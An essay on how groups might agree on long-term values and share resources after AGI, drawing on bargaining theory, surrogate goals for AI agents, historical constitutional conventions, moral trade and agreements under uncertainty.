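Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, study bargains that some of the parties could leave to make their own deal. They treat what a coalition could get that way as a constraint on the agreement, not as the point from which to measure the coalition's gains. Applying the same idea here would help A. Suppose B could secure a utility of 0.5 without A. A's share would fall to 0.17 if that became B's disagreement point, but would stay at 0.33 if it were only a minimum, because B already gets 0.67. B's threat to leave A at −0.5 would also have no effect, since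 lowering A's minimum doesn't change a deal that already gives A more. It would be difficult to get B to accept this rule, however, when B could do better by making threats.

### Redirecting threats towards something harmless

Another defence is to limit the damage from threats that still happen. Tobias Baumann, who works on ways to reduce suffering, proposes in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that agents adopt an extra goal that they don't otherwise care about. Others would then threaten this surrogate goal instead of anything important.

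Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain how a surrogate goal could work. In their example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob instructs his AI agent to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

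In the two-group example, a perfect surrogate goal would leave A at 0 instead of −0.5 when talks failed. If talks failed one time in ten, A's expected utility would rise from 0.34 to 0.39, while B's would stay at 0.73. A's share in a successful deal would still be 0.19, so the surrogate goal would protect A from executed threats but not from extortion.

Carrying out the surrogate threat has to be as bad for Alice as carrying out the real one, and she has to believe that the agent cares equally about both. This gives her no particular reason to switch to the surrogate threat. Bob could give her one by making his agent less willing to give in to the original threat, but this could backfire if she didn't notice the surrogate goal. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, considers the further problem that Alice may know better than Bob how much carrying out each threat would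 hurt her, for example by damaging her reputation. If burning money hurts her more than Bob thinks, she will keep threatening his business. If, to be safe, he makes the surrogate threat more attractive, she may threaten him more often.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow a surrogate goal in 101 written scenarios. Instructing a model to do so worked much less well than training it to answer surrogate and ordinary threats alike. A three-step method worked about as well as training and had the fewest side effects. The model first checks for a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as the ordinary threat, then answers the rewritten version without seeing the original. Hiding the original stops the model from dismissing the threat as harmless. The tests measured how the threatened agent responded, not whether an opponent would believe in the surrogate goal and change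 targets.

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, an idea that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off, and it is safe if the parties can be sure of this without agreeing on how their dispute would otherwise end.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of Chicken, in which two players each choose whether to dare or swerve. If each expects to dare while the other swerves, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who wins. But both can accept the new payoffs in the last column.

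| Choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The players write down "dare" or "swerve" and commit in advance to what they will do after each pair of answers. If both write "dare", for instance, they use a lottery to decide whether they both really dare or both swerve. In other cases they use an option that gives the first player 8 and the second 0, which the second would normally never choose. The first player then pays the second enough to produce the new payoffs in the table. For example, if the first wrote "dare" and the second "swerve", the first pays 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3.

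Every new payoff is halfway between the old one and 5, so the players' incentives don't change. If they play the new game as they would have played the old one, neither can end up worse off, and a clash harms both of them much less. But they must be able to make binding commitments together, and each must expect the other not to become bolder because a clash is less harmful. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such improvements exist in almost any game that isn't purely competitive if the players can also sell an outsider a contract that depends on the result. If an agreement covers all of a civilisation's resources, there might be no outsider to buy the contract.

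DiGiovanni and colleagues instead use renegotiation between hypothetical AI programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default way of bargaining, but if the defaults would lead to a wasteful result and both programs accept the same improvement, they switch to it. The two assistants could agree on the third meeting time this way. Each player does at least as well by being willing to renegotiate, provided the players don't expect anyone to punish that willingness.

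Under similar assumptions, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players who do the best they can given their own beliefs get at least as much as they would from the efficient outcome that is worst for them. For the assistants, this guarantees a meeting. In the two-group example, each group's worst efficient outcome gives it a payoff of 0, because everything goes to the other group. The guarantee would protect A from a payoff of −0.5, but it wouldn't entitle A to any resources.

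### Unequal power without threats

DiGiovanni and colleagues also describe how two parties could avoid a war over a territory by holding a lottery, in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. But the stronger side would keep its advantage.

Suppose B has a 90% chance of winning a war for all the resources, and the fighting would destroy a fifth of them. War would then give A an expected utility of 0.09 and B 0.72, so B would rather fight than accept a split that gives A more than 28%. This preference gives B leverage without B having to plan any harm for that purpose. If the groups apply Nash's rule with war as the disagreement point, A gets about 11% of the resources and a utility of 0.34.

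A division in proportion to numbers would give A 70%. If nobody can stop B from fighting, insisting on 70% means war, and A would do nearly four times as well by accepting 11% as by going to war. A then has good reason to accept the unequal deal to avoid war. That doesn't make the deal fair, and A could sign it while continuing to argue for a better one.

This reason disappears if a third party can prevent the war. A court doesn't award a mugger a share of the victim's money based on the mugger's strength, because the police can protect the victim without paying the mugger off. A civilisation with a comparable authority could start from equal shares, or from whatever else it considered fair, and wouldn't need to reward B for its army.

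A should also hesitate if the agreement would last much longer than B's advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that both the balance of power and what would happen without an agreement can change. If B's military lead is likely to last ten years, A might do better to offer a large payment for a ten-year truce than to give up 89% of the universe permanently. B would prefer a permanent deal for the same reason, and may refuse anything else while it is ahead.

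The case for making concessions to keep the peace doesn't justify neglecting those who can't fight, such as animals and future people, because leaving them out prevents no violence. They would have to depend on rules that protect them or on parties who care about them, and caring about them makes someone like Bob vulnerable to Alice's threats.

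## Constitutional conventions, where argument and bargaining mix

Constitutional conventions are the closest historical evidence on how a group might choose a civilisation's long-term values, because delegates have to write rules that will outlast them, for people who disagree about religion, property and who counts as a citizen. Delegates often work within reach of an army or an angry crowd. They argue, trade concessions, threaten each other and vote, sometimes all in the same week.

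### Philadelphia and Paris

The political theorist Jon Elster has compared two constitutional conventions. The first met in Philadelphia in 1787, where 55 delegates from twelve American states wrote the US Constitution in under four months. The second was the constituent assembly that about 1,200 representatives of the French clergy, nobility and commoners formed in 1789. It sat at Versailles and then in Paris, and finished its constitution in 1791.

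Elster distinguishes arguing from bargaining as ways of reaching agreement. People who argue give reasons that they claim are valid, while people who bargain make threats and promises that they claim are credible. *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* (Elster 2005) points out that a union and an employer can bargain over wages but can only argue about next year's inflation, just as they can't bargain over tomorrow's weather.

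Delegates to the Philadelphia convention both argued and bargained. Gunning Bedford of Delaware said that if the large states dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find "some foreign ally of more honor and good faith". Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania replied that the country had to unite and that "if persuasion does not unite it, the sword will." Both sides later rephrased these threats as warnings, meaning predictions of events the speaker doesn't control. The small states won an equal vote for every state in the Senate.

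In July 1789, the French king gathered troops near Versailles. Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, describes how the king offered to move the assembly to a quieter town if the soldiers bothered it. The members refused because they would have lost the protection of the Paris crowds. The Bastille fell soon afterwards, and the king sent the troops away.

The crowds could also intimidate the assembly, because it met in public. Radical members insisted on voting by roll call, and lists of their opponents circulated in Paris. Many members spoke and voted against their convictions out of fear. Elster thinks this fear did much to defeat the proposals for an upper house and an absolute royal veto.

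The Philadelphia delegates met in secret. James Madison later said that because of this, "no man felt himself obliged to retain his opinions" once he stopped believing them. Secrecy also made bargaining easier, because nobody had to pretend that a deal served the public. Elster finds some exceptionally good arguments and some exceptionally hard bargains in Madison's notes, but neither in the French records, where every speaker appealed to the public interest.

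In August 1789, three leading members of the French assembly privately offered the moderate Jean-Joseph Mounier an upper house and an absolute royal veto. In return, he would have to accept that the upper house could only delay laws, that the king would lose his power to dissolve the assembly, and that regular conventions would revise the constitution. Mounier refused, saying it was wrong to make concessions on a matter of principle, and then lost on both the upper house and the veto. People who see their long-term values as matters of principle may turn down good bargains for the same reason.

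### Why selfish delegates talk about the public good

Delegates with selfish aims use impartial language even when the public isn't watching, because admitting that a rule suited them would persuade nobody who didn't share their interest. Large parties tend to want electoral systems that favour them, but they say that the country needs stable government, while small parties want proportional representation and say that parliament should reflect the voters.

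Elster (2015), in *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making*, describes two ways this hypocrisy can limit what people ask for. Speakers who have appealed to a principle have to keep to it later, even when it hurts them. They also look insincere if the principle matches their interests too closely, so they may propose something that serves them less well. For example, wealthy delegates who wanted to keep poor people from voting sometimes proposed a literacy test, which a few rich people would fail and some poor people would pass.

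In the two-group example, A's delegates could hardly justify taking everything. They might instead argue for shares in proportion to population, which would give them 70%. If B's population later grew, B could use the same argument to claim a larger share.

Some delegates mean what they say. In 1990, Václav Havel's movement could have swept Czechoslovakia's first free election under a majority system, but he chose proportional representation, which gave his former Communist enemies seats in the assembly that would write the constitution. Elster adds that if nobody cared about the public interest, selfish people would gain nothing by appealing to it.

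### The bargain over slavery

Impartial language protects outsiders only if somebody at the convention objects to mistreating them. In Philadelphia, several states threatened to leave the union unless they could keep slavery, and Elster counts this among the threats that succeeded. Under the Constitution, three-fifths of a state's enslaved people counted toward its seats in the House of Representatives, so slaveholding states got extra seats for people who couldn't vote. Congress couldn't ban the import of slaves before 1808, and people who escaped to another state had to be returned. In exchange, the trading states of the north got a Congress that could regulate commerce by a simple majority.

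Some delegates from states without slavery supported the slaveholders' interests because they feared that too few states would otherwise ratify the Constitution. Elster comments that, from an impartial point of view, a constitution flawed by interest may be better than none. It is hard to tell whether that was true for enslaved people. A separate southern country might have kept slavery for longer, or might have been too weak to spread it westwards.

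Every party to the deal preferred it to no deal, so by the standards of bargaining theory it succeeded. But about 700,000 enslaved people, nearly a fifth of the population, had no delegates. By 1860 there were almost four million, and slavery ended only after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. A convention on long-term values could make the same kind of bargain about digital minds. If one powerful bloc threatened to walk out unless people were allowed to own digital minds, the others might agree in order to stop it from leaving.

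### Iceland and Chile

Recent conventions have tried to involve the public much more. After Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, protesters demanded a new constitution. According to the Oxford Politics Blog, 950 randomly chosen citizens discussed what it should contain, and voters then elected 25 people to write it. The Supreme Court annulled that election over procedural flaws. The University of Iceland's *The Constitutional Council (2011)* records that parliament appointed the winners to a council anyway, with the runner-up replacing one who declined.

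Iceland's constitutional council took suggestions from the public, finished its draft in four months and approved it by 25 votes to 0. The draft would have given votes equal weight across the country and put natural resources under national ownership. About half the electorate voted in an advisory referendum in October 2012, and the University of Iceland reports that 68% of voters wanted a new constitution based on the draft. Parliament did not ratify it in 2013, and according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, the reforms were still not in force in 2025.

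The legal scholar Björg Thorarensen notes that the annulled election had cast doubt on the council's legitimacy. A larger obstacle, in her account, was that two successive parliaments had to approve any change, with an election in between. Rural districts are overrepresented in parliament, so many members were voting on whether to reduce the power of their own districts. According to the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, opposition parties also attacked the draft vigorously, and the Venice Commission, a European advisory body, had raised concerns about it. Meanwhile the economy recovered, and Elster suspects that the anger behind the reform faded.

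In Chile, voters rejected the draft constitution. In 2020, 78% of them had chosen to replace the constitution dating from the Pinochet dictatorship. They then elected a convention of 155 members, with equal representation for men and women and 17 seats reserved for Indigenous peoples. Most members were independents. Every article needed two-thirds of the votes, but the right had won only 37 seats, too few to block any article.

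The resulting draft described Chile as a "plurinational" state and gave collective rights to Indigenous communities. About 62% of voters rejected it in September 2022, and Latinoamérica21's *Chile in its constitutional labyrinth* (2022) reports that approval won in only 8 of 345 communes. Voting was compulsory, unlike in the convention's election, and LSE (2022) reports that turnout was 85%, up from 43%. More people voted against the draft than had voted in that election, and LSE argues that the new voters decided the result.

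For the second attempt, the parties in Congress agreed on twelve principles, and appointed experts wrote a preliminary draft. An elected council of 51 then revised it. Right-wing parties won 34 of the seats, more than the three-fifths needed to approve text without votes from other parties. In December 2023, about 56% of voters rejected that draft too.

According to a survey reported in Dissent's *The Referendum in Chile*, people who voted against the first draft most often gave two reasons: a low opinion of the convention's members, and plurinationality. *Rethinking the Role of Issue-Voting in Referenda*, by Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez, reports an experiment that tested whether particular clauses caused the draft's defeat. It concludes that considerations other than the content mattered more than earlier research would predict. The political science site Good Authority describes another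 experiment, with 1,204 respondents. Calling the draft extreme and divisive increased opposition, but calling it reasonable and consensual did not increase support.

I-CONnect's *Making Sense of Chile's Failed Constituent Process* attributes the first failure mainly to the independents' majority, since political parties had controlled most successful conventions in recent decades. But the second attempt, which parties dominated, also failed. In both attempts, one political side could write the draft without the other's consent, then needed the country to approve it in a referendum. One-sided drafting could explain both results, but two votes in one country can't rule out other causes, such as unpopular politicians or weariness with the subject.

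### South Africa's two stages

South Africa's negotiators made a bargain first and left most of the drafting to an elected assembly. Talks to end apartheid had nearly collapsed over who should write the constitution. The white government would give up power only if it could help write it. The liberation movements insisted that only elected representatives could do so, and neither side had won a free election.

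The Constitutional Court's first judgment on the new constitution, available from the legal database MalawiLII, contains an account of the compromise. In 1993 the negotiators agreed on an interim constitution and a list of 34 principles, described in the interim constitution as a "solemn pact". The principles included equality before the law, an independent judiciary and a bill of rights. A parliament elected by all adults would then have two years to write the final constitution, which would need a two-thirds majority and the court's certification that every provision complied with the principles.

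The assembly held public meetings, invited submissions and published drafts. The African National Congress, which had led the fight against apartheid, held about 64% of the seats, so it needed votes from other parties. In May 1996 about 86% of the members approved the text. The court then heard objections from political parties, organisations and private citizens. In September it refused to certify the text, partly because the text protected the bill of rights too weakly against amendment and gave the provinces too little power. The assembly passed a corrected version in October. ConstitutionNet's *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* records that the court certified it.

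The court could check the text against the bargain but not judge whether the bargain was wise. Its approval was also final, so it could not have corrected a mistake it noticed afterwards.

A and B could copy this procedure by first agreeing that neither group may get less than a quarter of the resources, and then voting. A's majority would choose *t* = 0.75, which leaves B with a utility of 0.25 instead of 0. The first bargain largely settles the outcome where the groups' interests directly conflict, while wider deliberation has more influence on the questions that bargain leaves open.

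### Sequence, secrecy, ratification and amendment

Bargaining first can help when a powerful minority would otherwise refuse to take part. It isn't sufficient, since Chile's second attempt also began with agreed principles and still failed. South Africa's majority, unlike Chile's, needed votes from its opponents while it was drafting. In Spain, a small majority imposed a secular, left-wing constitution on its opponents in 1931, and civil war broke out five years later. In 1978 the parties instead sought consensus and traded concessions on the church, the provinces and economic policy, and that constitution is still in force.

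Elster recommends closed committees, where delegates can change their minds, and open plenary debates, where they have to justify the result. He thinks Spain may have come close to the best balance of secrecy and openness in 1978, when its committees met in secret. He would also hold a convention far from large cities and keep troops away, so that neither crowds nor soldiers could threaten it.

Elster argues that legislatures should neither write constitutions nor have a central role in ratifying them, because they tend to protect their own power. Iceland's experience supports his view on ratification. The Philadelphia delegates avoided the problem by sending their text to special state conventions instead of the state legislatures. They also decided that approval by nine of the thirteen states would be enough, although the existing rules required all of them. But these decisions broke their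 instructions, which were only to propose changes to the existing system. A convention on long-term values may ignore its mandate too.

Elster observes that countries rarely replace their constitutions except in a crisis, when people are least able to think calmly. Without a crisis, they may never agree. Canada's attempts failed in 1990 and 1992, although Sweden succeeded without a crisis in 1974. Elster recommends a time limit so that nobody can get their way by stalling. This counts against a global convention that governments keep extending.

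Elster thinks a constitution should be fairly easy to amend, because its drafters shouldn't favour their own generation's values. But a party that has bargained hard for something wants it to be difficult to change. The American drafters banned any amendment to the slave-import clause before 1808. They also provided that no state could lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, and that rule still stands.

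Even so, every constitution described here could be changed. France's lasted less than a year before the monarchy fell. The United States abolished slavery by amendment, and South Africa's parliament has amended its constitution more than a dozen times. Chileans rejected two drafts and kept their existing constitution, which they could still revise.

These conventions also dealt mostly with how to share power, and left later generations to decide what to use it for. Elster drew most of his evidence from Europe and North America, and nobody can rerun a convention with different rules to see what changes. Losing delegates could accept a result partly because they, or their children, might overturn it. Delegates choosing permanent values would not have that hope, so they would probably find it harder to agree and have more reason to walk out or fight.

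## Dividing resources and trading afterwards

A convention could make its job easier by dividing the available resources among people or groups instead of choosing one set of values for everyone. Each owner could use its share as it liked and trade with other owners. Nobody would have to accept another group's ethics or outvote it. The convention would still need a list of owners, a rule for the first division, and an authority to protect property and enforce contracts.

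Trade can't help in the two-group example because all the resources are alike and both groups want more of them. Real resources differ, and groups may value them differently.

Suppose near resources, those in our own part of the universe, make up 1% of the total. Suppose also that 70% of people are homebodies, who value only near resources, and 30% are expanders, who value every unit equally wherever it is. Each group starts with a share of near and distant resources proportional to its size. The expanders then trade their near resources (0.3% of the total) for the homebodies' distant ones (69.3%).

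| | Homebodies' utility | Expanders' utility |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional split | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| After trade | 1 | 0.99 |

Both groups get nearly everything they could want without either changing its mind. The terms are still negotiable, because the expanders would gain from any deal that brought them more than 0.3% of the total. Homebodies who found some other use for distant galaxies could therefore demand much more in return for them.

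### Trades that both sides think improve the world

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as any trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In the paper's main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about animal suffering, and Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to his cause. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the trade makes the world better.

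Even direct opponents can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. Their donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to send all $2,000 to Oxfam, which both support. The deal can work even if each thinks their own charity spends money twice as effectively as the other. Each would then value the two opposing donations together as much as $500 to their own charity, so each should accept if they think a dollar to Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar to their own charity.

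Both parties must prefer the trade to the default, Ord's name for the disagreement point. They also need two kinds of trust. Factual trust is confidence that the other side is keeping its promise. Repeated dealings can support it, as can a deposit that a cheat would forfeit. Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other side wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. Ord considers this harder to secure, because no contract can establish whether Paul was about to give up meat. Trade can also corrupt the default, because somebody who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start eating it in the hope that others will pay him to stop.

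Trading resources avoids some of these problems. An expander who buys a distant galaxy can use it, whatever the homebody had planned for it. But if an expander pays a homebody to treat digital minds well, the homebody might have done so for free, and the expander may be unable to check.

Distance makes it harder to check that both sides are keeping to a trade. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes a hypothetical trade in which Earl, on Earth, creates the kind of bliss that Andy values, while Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs digital copies of Earl. From space, a computer running copies of Earl would probably look much like one running bliss. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away, so a complaint would take about 2.5 million years to arrive. The essay proposes sending superintelligent monitors with every probe, but owners would then depend on whoever designed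 the monitors.

People have done little moral trade so far. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped supporters of different candidates swap votes between states, and a federal appeals court later ruled that this was legal. In 2012, the website Repledge planned to match donations to the Republicans with donations to the Democrats and send the money to charities instead. It closed before making any trades, apparently because of doubts about election law. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* expects superintelligence to make negotiation easy and contracts extremely reliable. That would remove several obstacles, but people still couldn't tell from a reliable contract what the other party would have done without it.

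### Why incompatible values leave little to trade

Trade helped the homebodies and expanders because they wanted different things. It helps much less when two groups want to use the same resources in different ways and both have linear values, meaning that each group values every additional unit of resources as much as the last.

Suppose two groups each own half of all resources. One cares only about bliss and the other only about wisdom. If each uses its half for what it values, both get a utility of 0.5. They might do better by creating a society whose members are both blissful and wise, which *Convergence and Compromise* calls a hybrid good. If this society achieved 90% of the possible value by each group's standards, using all the resources for it would give both groups 0.9. If it achieved only 50%, they would gain nothing.

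Forethought expects good hybrids to be rare between linear views. The most efficient way to produce bliss may be one particular kind of mind, and the most efficient way to produce wisdom may be another, so a compromise between the two could produce both inefficiently. Even a perfect hybrid would only double what each of two equal groups gets. A hundred equal groups could in principle gain a hundredfold, but they would need a single use of resources that was almost ideal on all hundred views.

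Groups with similar values may gain less from trade than groups with very different values. For example, Annie and Bob both care about worship, but they worship different gods, and nobody can serve both in one act. Either might find it easier to trade with Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment.

Groups could also gain by pooling their efforts. Ord describes two people who would achieve more by working together on either person's project, though each would rather work alone on their own project than join the other's. They could toss a coin to choose the project, or the person whose project they chose could redirect some donations to the other's favourite charity. Pooling helps only if large projects are more efficient than small ones.

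Without a good hybrid or gains from scale, how much a linear view achieves depends almost entirely on its initial share. Forethought guesses that altruists may be about ten times as common among people with linear values as in the whole population. If 0.1% of all people are altruists of this kind, they would make up about 1% of the people who want distant galaxies. After everyone else had sold their distant galaxies, the altruists' share of them might have risen from 0.1% to 1%, with people who have other aims controlling the remaining 99%.

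### Causes that everyone values a little

People whose main aims are incompatible may still all care slightly about the same cause. In economics, a public good is something that benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies the idea to things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as flourishing civilisations in galaxies they will never visit.

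Suppose 1,000 people each value a unit of resources given to such a cause at 0.01 of a unit kept for their own projects. Nobody gives alone, because they would lose 1 and gain 0.01. But if all of them give one unit, each person loses 1 and gains 10, because the cause receives 1,000 units.

Trade between pairs can't achieve this. If two people agree to give one unit each, each loses 1 and gains 0.02. A group needs more than 100 members before each member gains more than they lose. Even then, each member would rather let the others give. If 999 people give and one doesn't, that person gets 9.99 from the cause and keeps their own unit.

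The 1,000 people could sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone joins, but a single refusal, even by mistake, would cancel it. If the contract required only 900 signatures, each person could hope that 900 others would sign. Signing makes a difference only when exactly 899 others do. Forethought calculates that if everyone decides independently and has no reason to change their chance of signing, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds only a third of the time.

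Larger populations don't necessarily do better. With 100 million people who value the cause at a thousandth of 1% of their own projects, a successful contract would give each signatory $900 worth of benefit for $1, but on Forethought's model it would succeed about once in 100,000 attempts. People might also alter their own minds to stop caring about the cause, which would give the organisers no reason to ask them for money. Forethought found similar problems with several other voluntary schemes, although it spent less time on schemes with repeated rounds.

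Its preferred solution is a government that can tax people and spend the money on causes they vote for. All 1,000 people in the example should vote for a tax of one unit. But if 400 of them didn't value the cause at all, the other 600 would still gain 10 each for a payment of 1, so they would pass the tax and the 400 would lose a unit each. The government could exempt people who said they didn't care, but supporters would then have a reason to claim they didn't care either. Dividing resources therefore doesn't remove the need for collective decisions, or the risk that a majority will misuse them.

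Taxation also doesn't ensure that the money goes to the most widely shared cause. Suppose the 1,000 people belong to ten nations of 100, and each values a unit spent on their own nation at 0.2. A national tax of one unit per person then gives each person 20, twice as much as the universal cause. People might also agree to fund something terrible, such as excessive punishment. And many people today seem to give a fixed part of their income to good causes, however much good each dollar does. If they continue to do so, making their donations more effective won't lead them to give more.

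### Who gets what at the start

When groups have compatible values, the first division of resources can matter little. Suppose an authority auctions all resources to the homebodies and expanders, and everybody spends all their money. The expanders won't pay more for a near unit than for a distant one, so the homebodies could buy all the near resources, 1% of the total, with 1% of the money. If two groups had incompatible linear values instead, a group with 1% of the money would get only 1% of the resources it wants.

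An auction therefore favours whoever is rich when it takes place. Trammell and Ho (2026) warn in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that AGI may greatly increase capital owners' share of income, which would tend to increase inequality. The authority could give everyone an equal sum to bid with, which would bring the auction much closer to equal shares.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models an auction with three kinds of people. "Easygoers" buy the Milky Way and nearby galaxies and leave the rest. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with diverse flourishing beings, which the essay assumes is the right aim. "Rivals" want the same distant galaxies for an incompatible purpose. If bodhisattvas and rivals are equally rich, they divide those galaxies in proportion to their numbers.

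If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, a ruling group of 100 random people has only a 1% chance of including one, while a group of 100,000 almost certainly does. Beyond that, adding people hardly changes the share bodhisattvas can expect. In the essay's models, it is best to divide power among 10,000 to a million people, partly because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who would destroy everything. The essay says that these figures depend heavily on guesses and that the best number is probably higher.

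Letting whoever arrives first take the resources they find avoids an argument about how to divide them, but *A nightwatchman on every probe* points out that it gives everyone a reason to race. Racers may waste resources, and the losers may have nothing to trade. If the expanders seized everything, they would have a utility of 1 and the homebodies 0. The homebodies could not trade for even the nearest 1% unless they had something else to offer.

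Equal shares give everyone something to trade, but may not stay equal. In the epilogue of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario presented as a recommendation, people can exchange claims on space for assets on Earth. A critical response, *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, compares this to Russia after the Soviet Union, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply. Within a decade, a few owners had control. The critic thinks the stakes would be higher in space, because someone with 1,000 galaxies might be able to live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one.

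The critic proposes forbidding people to sell or mortgage their shares. In the example, this would leave the homebodies at 0.7 and the expanders at 0.3. A regulator could instead allow fair swaps and forbid only exploitative sales, but would have trouble telling them apart. The homebodies' trade could look exploitative because they gave up 231 units for every unit they received, but they still got all they wanted.

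The critic also suggests distributing only the resources within 1,000 light years now and leaving the rest for later rounds. *AI 2040*'s supplement on space governance raises a similar idea, distributing 10% of resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. Later rounds could correct mistakes and include people who didn't exist at the start. As with votes, a person's copies would have to share one allocation, or people would gain by copying themselves between rounds. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill also advises delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary.

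All these schemes assume that owners can keep what they receive. *On owning galaxies* ridicules the belief that people will be able to exchange company shares for galaxies after superintelligence arrives, and doubts that property rights would survive. If it is right, a group could keep its portion of the resources only if whoever controls the most powerful AI allowed it.

### What owners may do with their shares

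Even secure property is of little use if a majority can forbid what its owner wants to do with it. Forethought warns that majorities might ban things they don't especially value but a minority values greatly. If the homebodies banned settlement outside the near region, the expanders would have only 30% of the near resources, for a utility of 0.003. The homebodies would lose too, because they could no longer trade distant resources for the expanders' near ones and would stay at 0.7. Self-interested homebodies should therefore oppose the ban, but voters who disapprove of expansion or want to show loyalty to their side may still support it.

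A constitution could protect owners by allowing bans only on harm to others, but much of the worst harm might happen inside an owner's own share. An owner could fill a galaxy with minds that suffer or work as slaves, and those minds would own nothing they could use to buy their freedom. The supplement to *AI 2040* acknowledges that torture and slavery are hard to define, and suggests that advanced AI might have to work out the exact boundaries. Enforcement would also have to be nearly perfect. If a billion galaxies were privately owned and one owner in 1,000 evaded the rules, anything could happen in a million of those galaxies.

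Outsiders could pay owners to treat digital minds better. If good treatment costs the owner little, a small minority who cared about these minds could improve a great many lives this way. But payment also rewards owners for planning cruelty, as it would reward the man who starts eating meat, and an owner who plans cruelty in order to be paid is practising extortion. A ban avoids this problem, but the majority that passes it must first recognise the harm.

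Trade can also make the future worse for people who take no part in it. Before the homebodies and expanders trade, 69.3% of all resources belong to people who have no use for them and would probably leave them alone. Afterwards, the expanders settle all of them. Conservationists who value an untouched universe would regard the trade as a disaster. If they own near resources, they can compete with the expanders by offering these to the homebodies in exchange for distant ones. Ord recognises that trades can harm outsiders, but thinks it very unlikely that the harm would outweigh the benefits if people of all moral views traded.

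His answer works less well for people who object to what others do and would accept nothing in exchange for tolerating it. Someone who believes nobody should own the stars loses as soon as the shares are handed out. An abolitionist might accept less land in exchange for peace, but could not in good conscience accept a settlement that left slavery legal in the next galaxy.

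## Agreements made before anyone knows who will hold power

The homebodies and expanders can trade at any time, because each will always want something the other doesn't. Other deals have to be made before the outcome is known. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning, but not after lightning has struck the house. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this to AGI. Rivals who don't know which of them will come out ahead can agree to share. Once one of them knows it has won, it has nothing to gain from such an agreement, and the losers depend on its generosity. Putting off permanent decisions until people are wiser therefore risks losing the chance to make these agreements.

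The essay considers deals that depend on the parties not knowing who will get the larger share, how much there will be in total, or which moral views are correct.

### Two powers and one winner

Suppose the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Unless they reach an agreement, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take almost everything. Each has an even chance of winning, and the winner will have 10,000 units and the loser 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

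Forethought assumes that both have logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase in resources is worth as much to them as the one before. On this scale, 1 unit has a utility of 0, 100 units have 2, and 10,000 units have 4. The race has an expected utility of ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, the same as getting 100 units for certain. The even split guarantees each side fifty times that amount. Since each side would accept anything above 100 units, they can negotiate over the remaining 9,800.

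The surplus shrinks as one side becomes more likely to win the race. If the US wins with probability *p*, its expected utility from racing is 4*p*, so it needs at least 10 to the power 4*p* units to accept a deal. China needs at least 10 to the power 4(1 − *p*).

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
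| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides prefer an even split to the race as long as the chance of a US win is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, they can still make a deal, but only an uneven one. If the US has a 99% chance of winning, China can get at most about 9% of the resources in a deal.

Waiting reduces the surplus on average, although the odds might become more even. Suppose the US has a 90% chance today, and next year's news will move that to either 80% or 100% with equal probability. The surplus will then be about 8,400 at 80% or nothing at 100%, an average of 4,200, compared with 6,016 now.

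The leader may want to wait anyway. If the two sides always divide the surplus evenly, signing today gives the US 6,989 units and China 3,011. The US values waiting as much as a guaranteed 7,609 units, while China values it as much as a guaranteed 65. China could therefore offer the US 8,000 today and keep 2,000, and both would do better than if they waited.

All of this depends on both powers being risk-averse. If they valued every unit equally, the race would be worth about 5,000 units to each, and an even split would be worth almost no more than that.

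The example also assumes that somebody will win outright. Forethought argues that voluntary deals leave nobody else worse off, and that two powers are better than one because people can compare their systems and the powers can trade. A third country can accept that argument if it would have got nothing anyway. But if AGI would otherwise have left power spread among many countries, an agreement between two of them to divide everything would leave the rest worse off.

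### Bets on abundance and on ethics

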